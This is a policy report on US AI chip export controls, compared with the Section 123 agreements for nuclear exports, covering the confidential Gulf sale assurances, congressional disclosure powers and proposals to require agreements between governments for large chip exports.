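# Proposals for Statutory Bilateral Agreements on Large AI Chip Exports

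## How US law treats nuclear exports and AI chip exports

AI chips are specialised processors that supply most of the computing power behind large AI models. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the most capable ones. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of these chips, chiefly to limit what Chinese companies and the Chinese military can build with them. To ship them to a restricted destination, a company applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency. The importing country's government sometimes gives assurances about how the buyer will guard and use the chips. No statute requires these assurances, and most of their terms are confidential.

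Nuclear exports face stricter rules than chip exports. An American company cannot sell a reactor or its fuel abroad unless the United States and the customer's country have a public agreement in force. Congress set the minimum terms by statute and has the chance to reject each agreement. Several proposals would bring chip exports closer to that model. Some would forbid large shipments to any country without a comparable "AI chip agreement"; others would keep the licence system but let Congress review the licences.

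### Nuclear exports under section 123

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and added strict conditions in 1978 to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Section 123 of the act bars the United States from significant civilian nuclear cooperation with another country until the two governments have concluded an agreement. Significant cooperation covers reactors, critical reactor parts and reactor fuel, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for members of Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). The United States has concluded more than 20 Section 123 agreements with individual countries, and similar ones with the European Atomic Energy Community and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

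An agreement allows nuclear trade but does not guarantee it, as happened with China. Congress approved an agreement with Beijing in 1985, but the same law barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the goods only for peaceful purposes. Congress also suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. President Clinton made the certification in January 1998, and cooperation could begin that March.

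Section 123 lists nine criteria that an agreement with a country without nuclear weapons must meet. In plain words:

1. Safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) stay on transferred material and equipment permanently.
2. The country accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, whoever supplied it ("full-scope" safeguards).
3. The country uses nothing transferred for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.
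4. The United States may demand the goods back if the country explodes a nuclear device or breaks off its IAEA safeguards agreement.
5. The country passes nothing on to anyone else without US consent.
6. The country keeps transferred material physically secure.
7. The country does not enrich or reprocess the material without US approval in advance.
8. The United States approves in advance how the country stores transferred plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
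9. All these conditions also cover whatever the country makes or builds with sensitive nuclear technology transferred under the agreement.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from spent fuel. Either can yield material for a bomb, so the United States keeps a veto over both.

The nine criteria are a minimum, and American negotiators can ask for more. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, a commitment that a State Department spokesperson later called "the gold standard". Congress has never written that commitment into the act, but it added a separate requirement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. The president generally cannot send Congress the paperwork for an agreement with a country that has no Additional Protocol, a supplementary accord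 that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. To make an exception, the president must report to Congress on how the agreement would serve US security and then wait 90 days.

The president may also exempt an agreement from any of the nine criteria after finding that the requirement would seriously harm US nonproliferation aims or otherwise endanger US security. Both chambers of Congress must then approve the agreement, whereas a non-exempt agreement takes effect unless Congress blocks it. Kerr and Nikitin classify every agreement now in force as non-exempt, although Congress waived some requirements for India in a separate 2006 law.

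For an ordinary agreement, the State Department negotiates the text, and the president must keep the foreign affairs committees of both chambers informed of the talks. The department then writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, an unclassified account of how the agreement meets the criteria, with a classified annex. The president determines in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to US security and submits it to Congress. The president consults the committees for at least 30 days, and a 60-day formal review follows, during which the committees hold hearings and recommend approval or disapproval. The agreement may enter into force unless a joint resolution of disapproval has become law by the end of the review.

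The 90 days are days of "continuous session", so weekends count but long recesses may not. If Congress adjourns for good at the end of its final session, the count starts again. Thailand's agreement was signed in January 2025 and entered into force that July, just under six months later, while Turkey's took almost eight years. Most agreements last 30 years, but terms range from 15 years for Turkey to 50 for Indonesia, and Taiwan's has no end date. Some renew automatically. If an agreement has no renewal terms, the governments must negotiate a new one and take it through Congress again.

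Even with an agreement in force, each export needs its own authorisation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, licenses exports of reactors and fuel. It checks conditions that largely repeat the nine criteria: safeguards, no explosive use, physical security, and no retransfer or reprocessing without consent. The executive branch must also judge that the export would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". If the commission finds that an export fails the conditions, the president can override it by executive order, but must first submit the order to Congress and wait 60 days of continuous session.

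Congress also required nuclear exports to stop if the president determines that a country without nuclear weapons has exploded a nuclear device or abandoned its safeguards, or that any country has materially violated its agreement with the United States or helped another state towards a bomb. The president can waive the cut-off, and Congress again has 60 days to object.

Some nuclear trade falls outside section 123. Companies can share much unclassified reactor know-how with only the energy secretary's authorisation. Exports of nuclear-related "dual-use" goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones, are controlled by the Commerce Department and don't require an agreement either. AI chips are also dual-use goods controlled by the Commerce Department, so their closest legal counterparts in nuclear trade are goods that companies can export without an agreement between governments.

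### AI chip exports under BIS licences

Chip export licences are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that Congress used ECRA to give the president authority over exports of dual-use items and over what happens to them afterwards, including re-export to a third country and transfer within the destination country. BIS, which exercises that authority, writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number and a reason for control.

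US export controls can cover items made wholly abroad with US technology, even if the items never enter the United States. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes more than a dozen "foreign direct product" rules under which such items may need a licence. These rules matter for AI chips because factories in Taiwan make many of the leading ones.

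ECRA contains no list of terms that an importing country must accept. Congress set broad aims, such as denying other countries a significant contribution to their military potential, and left BIS to decide by regulation which chips, destinations and users to control. BIS can act quickly. Its latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of publication, with 60 days for public comment afterwards. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. (Readers who look up the rule will find "super intelligence", or SI, where they expect AI; an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.)

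#### Which chips

BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP, a measure that it introduced in October 2023 with its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The calculation is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

TPP counts each multiply-and-add step, the basic arithmetic of a neural network, as two operations, and uses the chip's highest result across its number formats. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length thus keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's score simply by quoting its speed in a different format.

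A data-center chip falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a on the control list, if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of chip. BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise assemble the same computing power from many smaller chips, each below the main threshold. Less powerful chips fall under 3A090.b, and computers that contain controlled chips fall under 4A090.

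#### Which destinations and buyers

BIS sorts countries into groups, which it lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of its regulations. As of December 2026, exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to destinations in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China, including Hong Kong, is in D:5. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, which is why chip sales to the Gulf need licences.

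The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to a user or place that the licence does not allow. Under a large exception for those five countries, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips there without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. Shipments to Britain, Germany or Japan need no licence on grounds of destination.

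The licence requirement can depend on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips are going, so they need one to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany just as they do to supply its parent. After doubts arose in 2025 about whether this rule still applied, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, which the legal note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises. The guidance itself (2026) allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

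Until November 2026, none of this applied to remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network without possessing them. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that selling cloud computing capacity was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips located in a third country even if it could not lawfully buy them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traces this history. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center supplying more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H200s) to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so exporters cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

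The new control also applies if a data center starts to supply Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then obtain a licence. Operators that were already doing so on the day of publication have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shopper sees, are exempt.

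At the end of 2026, the chip export rules consisted of a country list and two further tests, for Chinese ownership and Chinese use. They replaced the AI Diffusion Rule, a much wider scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and that never came into use. It would have required licences worldwide and given groups of countries different allowances of computing power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The rescission also removed the export classification for the weights of advanced AI models, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who has them can copy.

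#### What a licence can require

BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of denial, which in practice amounts to a ban, and others case by case. It can move a product from one track to the other by amending its regulations. It did so in January 2026, when it opened case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200 and similarly powerful chips, a month after President Trump announced that such sales would go ahead.

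The same rule, published in the Federal Register, sets detailed conditions. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. The exporter must show that the sales will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. The receiving company must screen its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. For approvals in the Gulf, the administration announced only that licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

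ECRA forbids charging any fee in connection with a licence application, the only condition that Congress expressly ruled out. The administration nevertheless wanted 25 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. It collects this share as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, and the Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the tariff complies with ECRA's ban on fees.

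These conditions apply to companies. No provision of ECRA makes a chip licence depend on a promise by the importing country's government, and the US government has sought such promises only country by country. In the November 2026 rule, however, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that they might face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. A government facing these measures has no agreed text to appeal to and no list of the acts that would trigger them.

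Congress does not vote on AI chip export licences, which take effect when BIS grants them. Members have introduced bills that would let Congress block certain chip sales. The public can read the regulations but sees little else, because ECRA protects information in licence applications from disclosure unless the commerce secretary finds that release would serve the national interest. A licence normally lasts four years, and BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it before then.

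### The two systems side by side

| Feature | Nuclear exports | AI chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act: a Section 123 agreement with the country, then a licence for each export | Export Control Reform Act: a BIS licence where the regulations require one; no agreement necessary |
| Fixed criteria | Nine in statute; the president can grant exemptions, but Congress must then approve the agreement | None in statute for the importing country; BIS sets thresholds, destinations and conditions by regulation |
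| Role of Congress | Reviews each agreement for 90 days of continuous session and can block it by joint resolution | No review of licences; members have proposed bills to create one |
| Publication | Agreement text and unclassified assessment are public; one annex is classified | Regulations are public; licences and government assurances are mostly confidential |
| Duration | Usually 30 years, with permanent safeguards on what was transferred | Usually four years for a licence; BIS can change the rules at any time |

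## The confidential assurances behind chip sales to the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have given the main government-to-government assurances on AI chips, promising to keep the chips secure and away from unauthorized users. Both governments and Washington have announced details of the resulting sales but not of the assurances.

### What an assurance is

A licence condition binds companies. If BIS requires armed guards at a data center and the guards never appear, the licence holder has broken US law, and BIS can fine it or revoke the licence, but the host government has violated no obligation. An assurance commits that government, which controls things that a company does not, such as customs posts, courts and visas for American inspectors.

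The document that contains an assurance determines how firmly it binds a government. In a binding international agreement, such as a Section 123 agreement, both sides accept obligations under international law, whereas a memorandum of understanding usually records only what they intend to do. A government that ignores such a memorandum breaks its promise without breaking the law, though the United States may well refuse the next export licence.

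Companies also make their own pledges. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, promised to divest from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which cleared the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft in 2024, according to Hawkins's November 2025 Bloomberg report, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, has publicly pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. Neither pledge is a government assurance, although the distinction is less clear for G42 because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

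The Trump administration required Saudi Arabia to give assurances before it could buy advanced chips. The public learned of this in March 2026, when Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters on a leaked draft of a US export rule. The draft was about other countries but mentioned the existing Saudi requirement.

### The sales since May 2025

The UAE arrangement dates back to the Biden administration. In September 2024, the US and UAE governments said they would develop a memorandum of understanding on AI (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued statement on United States and United Arab Emirates cooperation*). The large commercial announcements came in May 2025, when President Trump toured the Gulf. The UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).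 Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI (G42, 2025). In Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 of its GB300 chips, then its most advanced.

The planned exports still needed licences. BIS first approved American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, to use advanced chips in the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had to meet "very strict conditions". Emirati and Saudi buyers waited until 19 November 2025, when Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, was visiting Washington. That day the Commerce Department announced approvals for G42 and Humain in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, allowing them to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Hawkins reported that this limit applied to each company.

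Only one of the statement's four short paragraphs concerns the terms. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". The present tense suggests that officials and companies were still settling at least some details on the day of the announcement.

An allowance of 35,000 chips is small compared with the Gulf's plans. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated the need at roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt. At that rate, G42's allowance would fill about 7 percent of Stargate UAE, or 1.4 percent of the full campus. Humain said on the day of the approvals that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times its allowance. Soliman argued that the approvals mattered mainly because they set up the legal mechanism for much larger sales.

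In the UAE's case, BIS soon replaced that mechanism. American and Emirati officials met on 26 March 2026, and the State Department afterwards promised "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). On 10 July BIS dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved recipients. The rule, which appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the UAE out of country group D:4 and put it in A:5, a group of close partners that includes Germany and Japan. That move alone would normally have freed every buyer in the country from the chip licence requirement. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE specifically and exempted:

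- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, another Emirati company.

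The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not specify what becoming a US company would involve.

The July rule makes the confidential terms harder to locate because BIS normally imposes security requirements as conditions of a licence, and G42 no longer needs a licence. The rule sets no ceiling on the chips G42 may receive and no security standard for its data centers. General restrictions on military and other prohibited uses still apply, but any stricter duties on new shipments would have to come from somewhere else, such as the agreement between the two governments or an undertaking G42 gave to BIS. The rule describes the exemptions as consistent with a "May 2025 U.S.-UAE Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework", but it does not reproduce the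 framework.

Saudi Arabia remains under the licence system. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more processors and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year. Fifty megawatts of that capacity is for an American customer that the companies did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). It is unclear whether these processors count towards the 35,000 that Commerce approved in 2025, or how many chips have reached either country.

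### What the public knows about the terms

Hawkins's sources said the November 2025 approvals came under broader bilateral deals, which followed months of negotiation and included terms against diverting sensitive technology to adversaries. The sources declined to describe the security conditions for G42 and Humain. The table combines their account with the official statements.

| Subject | Officially stated | Reported by the press | Not publicly known |
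|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents in November 2025; no ceiling for approved UAE recipients since July 2026 | The 35,000 applied to each company | Chips delivered so far |
| Site security | "Rigorous" requirements; G42 operates a "Regulated Technology Environment" | Microsoft met "very strict conditions" | The standard that sites, networks and staff must meet |
| Diversion | BIS's general rules, including its November 2026 limits on serving Chinese companies remotely | The bilateral deals contain terms against it | The wording of those terms, and any inspection rights |
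| Government promises | UAE access continues "with demonstrable security compliance" | Saudi Arabia had to give assurances | The texts and their legal status |
| Chinese suppliers | Humain's public vow not to buy from Huawei | G42's promises to US lawmakers | Whether either pledge is also a licence condition |
| Breach | BIS "will monitor compliance" | Nothing specific | What counts as a breach, and what would follow |

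The documents' official names do not show whether the documents are binding. The Commerce Department wrote of "landmark" AI partnership agreements with both countries, while BIS called the UAE document a "technology cooperation deal" in one passage of its July rule and a "framework" in another. Lawyers decide whether a document is binding largely from its wording, such as whether the parties "shall" do something or "intend" to. Without the text, an outsider cannot tell whether the UAE owes the United States anything under international law.

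The limits BIS set on serving Chinese customers are now public in its November 2026 remote-access rule, whatever the Gulf governments promised privately about those customers.

### Why the terms are confidential

The Gulf terms are secret by default, as is all licence information. The relevant provision of ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, protects the application, the licence, the reasons for the decision and any advisory opinion. It also protects information that the government obtains or furnishes "in connection with any international agreement, treaty, or other obligation", which could well cover an assurance from a foreign ministry. The commerce secretary can lift this protection in the national interest, and so could publish the Gulf requirements without new legislation.

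Congress has better access than the public because ECRA gives BIS no authority to withhold information from it. If the chair or ranking minority member of a committee with jurisdiction asks for a licence file, BIS must provide it. The committee may disclose confidential material only if the full committee determines that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest". The minority party can therefore obtain the Gulf licences but needs votes from the majority to publish them.

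In a House debate in May 2025, a speaker complained that licensing data "can be difficult for Congress to gain access to" (Congressional Record, 2025). That August, Congress amended ECRA to require reports on licence applications that name each applicant and end user and give the item, its estimated value and the decision. The amendment, now in the U.S. Code's *§ 4815. Licensing*, covers only buyers that are in a country under a US arms embargo and appear on one of two BIS blacklists. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not under such an embargo, so members of Congress who want to see the G42 and Humain files must still request them.

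#### The China disclosure of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its power to publish the documents, after members voted that day to release them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee's press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), credits the chairman, but the law requires a determination by the full committee. The committee called the publication of the documents the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

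The records covered Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Tencent could receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as suspected smuggling fronts.

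The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May. Nvidia said it had made limited, lawful shipments and had since stopped sending H200s to China.

The release gave the two sides common figures for the first time, but they still disagreed about what the figures showed. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said they called into question whether the Commerce Department had carried out "any serious national security review", since alleged military companies accounted for more than 30 percent of the chips. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had turned down most of what companies asked for and concluded that it was not approving everything "willy nilly". BIS said that several agencies had taken part in the decisions.

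No comparable release exists for the Gulf. The committee could make one under the same provision, but unlike the earlier one, it would expose dealings with partner governments. A file on Humain might contain promises that Riyadh made expecting them to stay private.

### Whether the Case-Zablocki Act requires publication

Besides ECRA's confidentiality clause, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 also bears on the assurances. It requires the secretary of state to send Congress the text of international agreements other than treaties. Congress passed it after senators uncovered secret commitments to foreign governments. For fifty years the executive branch could avoid the requirement by keeping a document non-binding.

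Congress narrowed that gap in December 2022, with changes that took effect in September 2023. The act now also covers non-binding documents that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, and others that the chair or ranking member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The State Department must report to Congress every month and publish most of the texts on its website within 120 days. The exceptions include classified texts.

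The UAE framework looks like the kind of document Congress had in mind. If it is binding, the original act applies; otherwise, the test is whether its impact is significant. BIS has cited the framework to support giving the Emirati armed forces and two Emirati companies access to advanced chips without a licence, which suggests that it is. A letter from a Saudi minister supporting one company's licence would be a harder case. It might count as a one-sided statement rather than an instrument between two governments, and officials could cite ECRA's confidentiality clause to withhold it.

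It is unclear whether the State Department has reported or published any of the Gulf documents under the act. The Commerce Department's November 2025 statement and BIS's July 2026 rule both rely on the bilateral agreements, but neither mentions a report to Congress or where to find the text. This is only weak evidence that no report was made, because the State Department can send Congress a document without publishing it. A written request from one committee chair or ranking member would make a non-binding framework subject to the reporting requirement, regardless of how significant its impact is.

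### The arguments over publishing the terms

Some of the reasons for secrecy are hard to dispute. Licence files can reveal who is buying which chips, how many and at what price, which is commercially sensitive because Nvidia and AMD compete for the same customers. A detailed security plan would also help a smuggler or a foreign intelligence service, especially if it showed where guards are posted or when inspectors visit.

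Negotiators also have a reason to keep terms confidential, because once one country's terms are public, the next country will ask for the same or better. The Gulf deals also involved much more than chip security, and officials can trade one issue for another more easily in private. The Commerce Department has said that both governments agreed to invest in the United States. When the UAE's ambassador welcomed the November approval, he mentioned Emirati investment in American data centers and chip factories (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) linked the July rule to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran.

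Those trades also give outsiders a reason to want to see the terms. If a country gains access to chips after promising both tight security and large investments, nobody outside the two governments can tell how much the security promise influenced the decision. Similarly, only people who know the standard behind the State Department's phrase "demonstrable security compliance" can judge whether G42 has met it.

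Soliman, who favours the sales, wants the requirements published for commercial reasons. In his January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, he argued that a public standard would give chipmakers and data center operators the certainty to invest. It would hold every trusted partner to the same rules on physical security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. It would also show other governments how to qualify, which he expected to draw emerging markets towards American rather than Chinese technology.

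The concerns about trade secrets and site security justify withholding details, but not the whole standard. BIS published its conditions for H200 sales to China but kept individual licences confidential. An exporter can therefore look up what a Chinese buyer must do to receive an H200, but not what Humain had to do to receive a GB300. Nuclear agreements are similarly divided into a public text and a classified annex. Withholding details would not resolve the negotiators' objection, because even a short public standard would limit their freedom to offer one government easier terms than another. Soliman sees this limit as a benefit, since he wants all trusted partners to meet the same requirements.

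## Proposals to make large exports depend on an agreement between governments

With a published standard, other governments would know what Washington expected of them, but BIS could still relax the standard for a favoured buyer. Requiring an agreement would remove that discretion, because BIS could license exports above a set size only to countries with an AI chip agreement in force.

If Congress copied the nuclear model in full, the agreement would bind both governments, and large exports could not go ahead without it. A statute would set its minimum terms, Congress could reject it, and the public could read it. The requirement would also have a size threshold, which has no real counterpart in section 123. That section applies to kinds of goods, so even one reactor needs an agreement. Chips need a threshold because a university laboratory and a gigawatt data center can buy the same chip.

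No bill or paper appears to combine all five features, and no author appears to have explicitly proposed a "123 agreement" for AI chips or compute. Comparisons between chips and uranium are common, but they usually support other ideas. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for instance, sets the goal of treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by which it means knowing where they are and keeping them from rogue actors. In Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, described in Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), covers individual sales to adversaries, not agreements with partners. The closest things to an agreement requirement are two executive-branch rules, neither ever used, and several proposals by policy analysts.

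### The AI Diffusion Rule's optional arrangements

The Biden administration's worldwide licence requirement would have divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could expect approval or an exemption. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could expect refusal. All other countries, including Poland and the UAE, would have received an allowance.

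The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set the allowance at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the usual yardstick for AI computing, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allowance in chips was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would generally approve applications until a country had used up its allowance, and refuse them after that. A government could up to double the allowance, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving assurances to the United States. BIS left space in the regulations to list the countries that had given them, but the list was empty when the rule came out.

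The clause on doubling did not list the promises a government had to make. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, was only slightly more specific. It said that the arrangements would align a country's "export control, clean energy, and technology security efforts" with those of the United States. Clean energy is an odd item to include if the purpose was to stop smuggling, which suggests that officials already had wider bargains in mind.

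A government that declined to sign kept its initial allowance of 50,000 H100s, and its companies could obtain more in other ways. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could order about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A company that wanted more could apply to become a "National Validated End User", a status for data center operators that met BIS's security standards. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the limit for such a company at about 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027. The 2027 limit is more than three times the doubled national allowance of 100,000.

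BIS could ask the host government for assurances before approving one of these operators, but it did not have to. For the largest projects, the rule therefore relied mainly on vetting companies. It rewarded governments for reaching an agreement but did not make large exports depend on one.

### The draft rule of March 2026

The Trump administration's Commerce Department later drafted a rule that relied much more on host governments. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Close allies had no general exemption. The demands rose with the number of chips:

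| Chips | What the draft reportedly demanded |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | A licence, or an exemption if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| Over 200,000 | Host-government involvement, security commitments and investment in American AI infrastructure |

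Two news organisations reported these details, each describing a text that the government never published. Alper and Nellis reported the government assurances and the site visits. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) cites Bloomberg's account, in which the tiers are measured in Nvidia GB300 chips and the top tier applies to a single company's chips in one country. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, predicted that companies above 1,000 chips would need American approval before they could apply for a licence, and that they would have to disclose their business models and customers.

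The two accounts differ on the top step. Reuters reported that a foreign government might have to either invest in American data centers or give security guarantees, while Bloomberg reported that the United States would approve such exports only to allies that did both.

Bloomberg described the investment as "matching", but the draft contained no ratio. A country might have had to invest as much in the United States as it spent at home, or much less, and officials could have asked different countries for different amounts. None of the nine nuclear criteria requires a customer to invest in the United States.

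The Commerce Department said it wanted to formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, in which two Gulf countries agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters the rule could reduce smuggling to China. But he thought its worldwide scope raised concerns that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies" more than security.

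A White House official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls", as quoted in the Fudan analysis. The government recorded the rule as withdrawn on 13 March, about a week after the first reports, and gave no reason, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Three days later the Commerce Department opened the next phase of its American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of American companies that sell complete AI systems abroad. The program focuses on helping exporters rather than setting terms for foreign governments.

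### Where the Gulf approvals would have fallen

The November 2025 allowances for G42 and Humain, 35,000 GB300s each, fall under the draft's second step. So each company would have needed assurances from its government but no matching investment. Saudi Arabia, Humain's home country, had already given assurances.

Humain's stated longer-term aim is to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, three times the top step of 200,000. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes a preliminary understanding in 2025 under which the UAE would receive 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. G42 would have reached the top step in two years. The American companies would have received 400,000 chips a year in total, but each might have stayed below the top step for some time because the draft counted each company separately.

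Data center plans usually give electrical power instead of chip numbers. Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which the previous section used, works out at 2 kilowatts per chip. On that figure:

200,000 GB300s × 2 kilowatts = 400 megawatts

That is two fifths of Stargate UAE's capacity. At the lower steps, 1,000 chips would draw 2 megawatts and 100,000 would draw 200 megawatts. G42's 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts.

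Other sources imply higher figures. Humain's October 2026 plan for up to 84 megawatts and about 27,000 processors implies roughly 3 kilowatts each. That would put the top step at about 620 megawatts, although those processors may not be GB300s. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) pairs the whole gigawatt of Stargate UAE with only about 100,000 GB300s, or 10 kilowatts per chip, which would put the top step at 2,000 megawatts. But those chips may be meant for only the first part of the site. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain 2026) cites a report that the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026, and 100,000 chips in 200 megawatts again gives 2 kilowatts each. A range of 400 to 600 megawatts is therefore more plausible.

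The Diffusion Rule would have been much tighter. CSIS calculated that the rule's allowance of 50,000 H100s was equivalent to about 13,200 GB300s, because the GB300 is much more powerful. Doubling the allowance would have raised it to about 26,400 GB300s. The approval for G42 alone would have exceeded the UAE's doubled allowance for all buyers through 2027, unless G42 had qualified separately as a validated operator.

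### Setting a size threshold

The March draft's highest threshold was about 15 times the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for an entire country. But the draft also involved governments in much smaller exports, starting at 1,000 GB300s (about 3,800 H100s), a threshold many ordinary commercial data centers would exceed.

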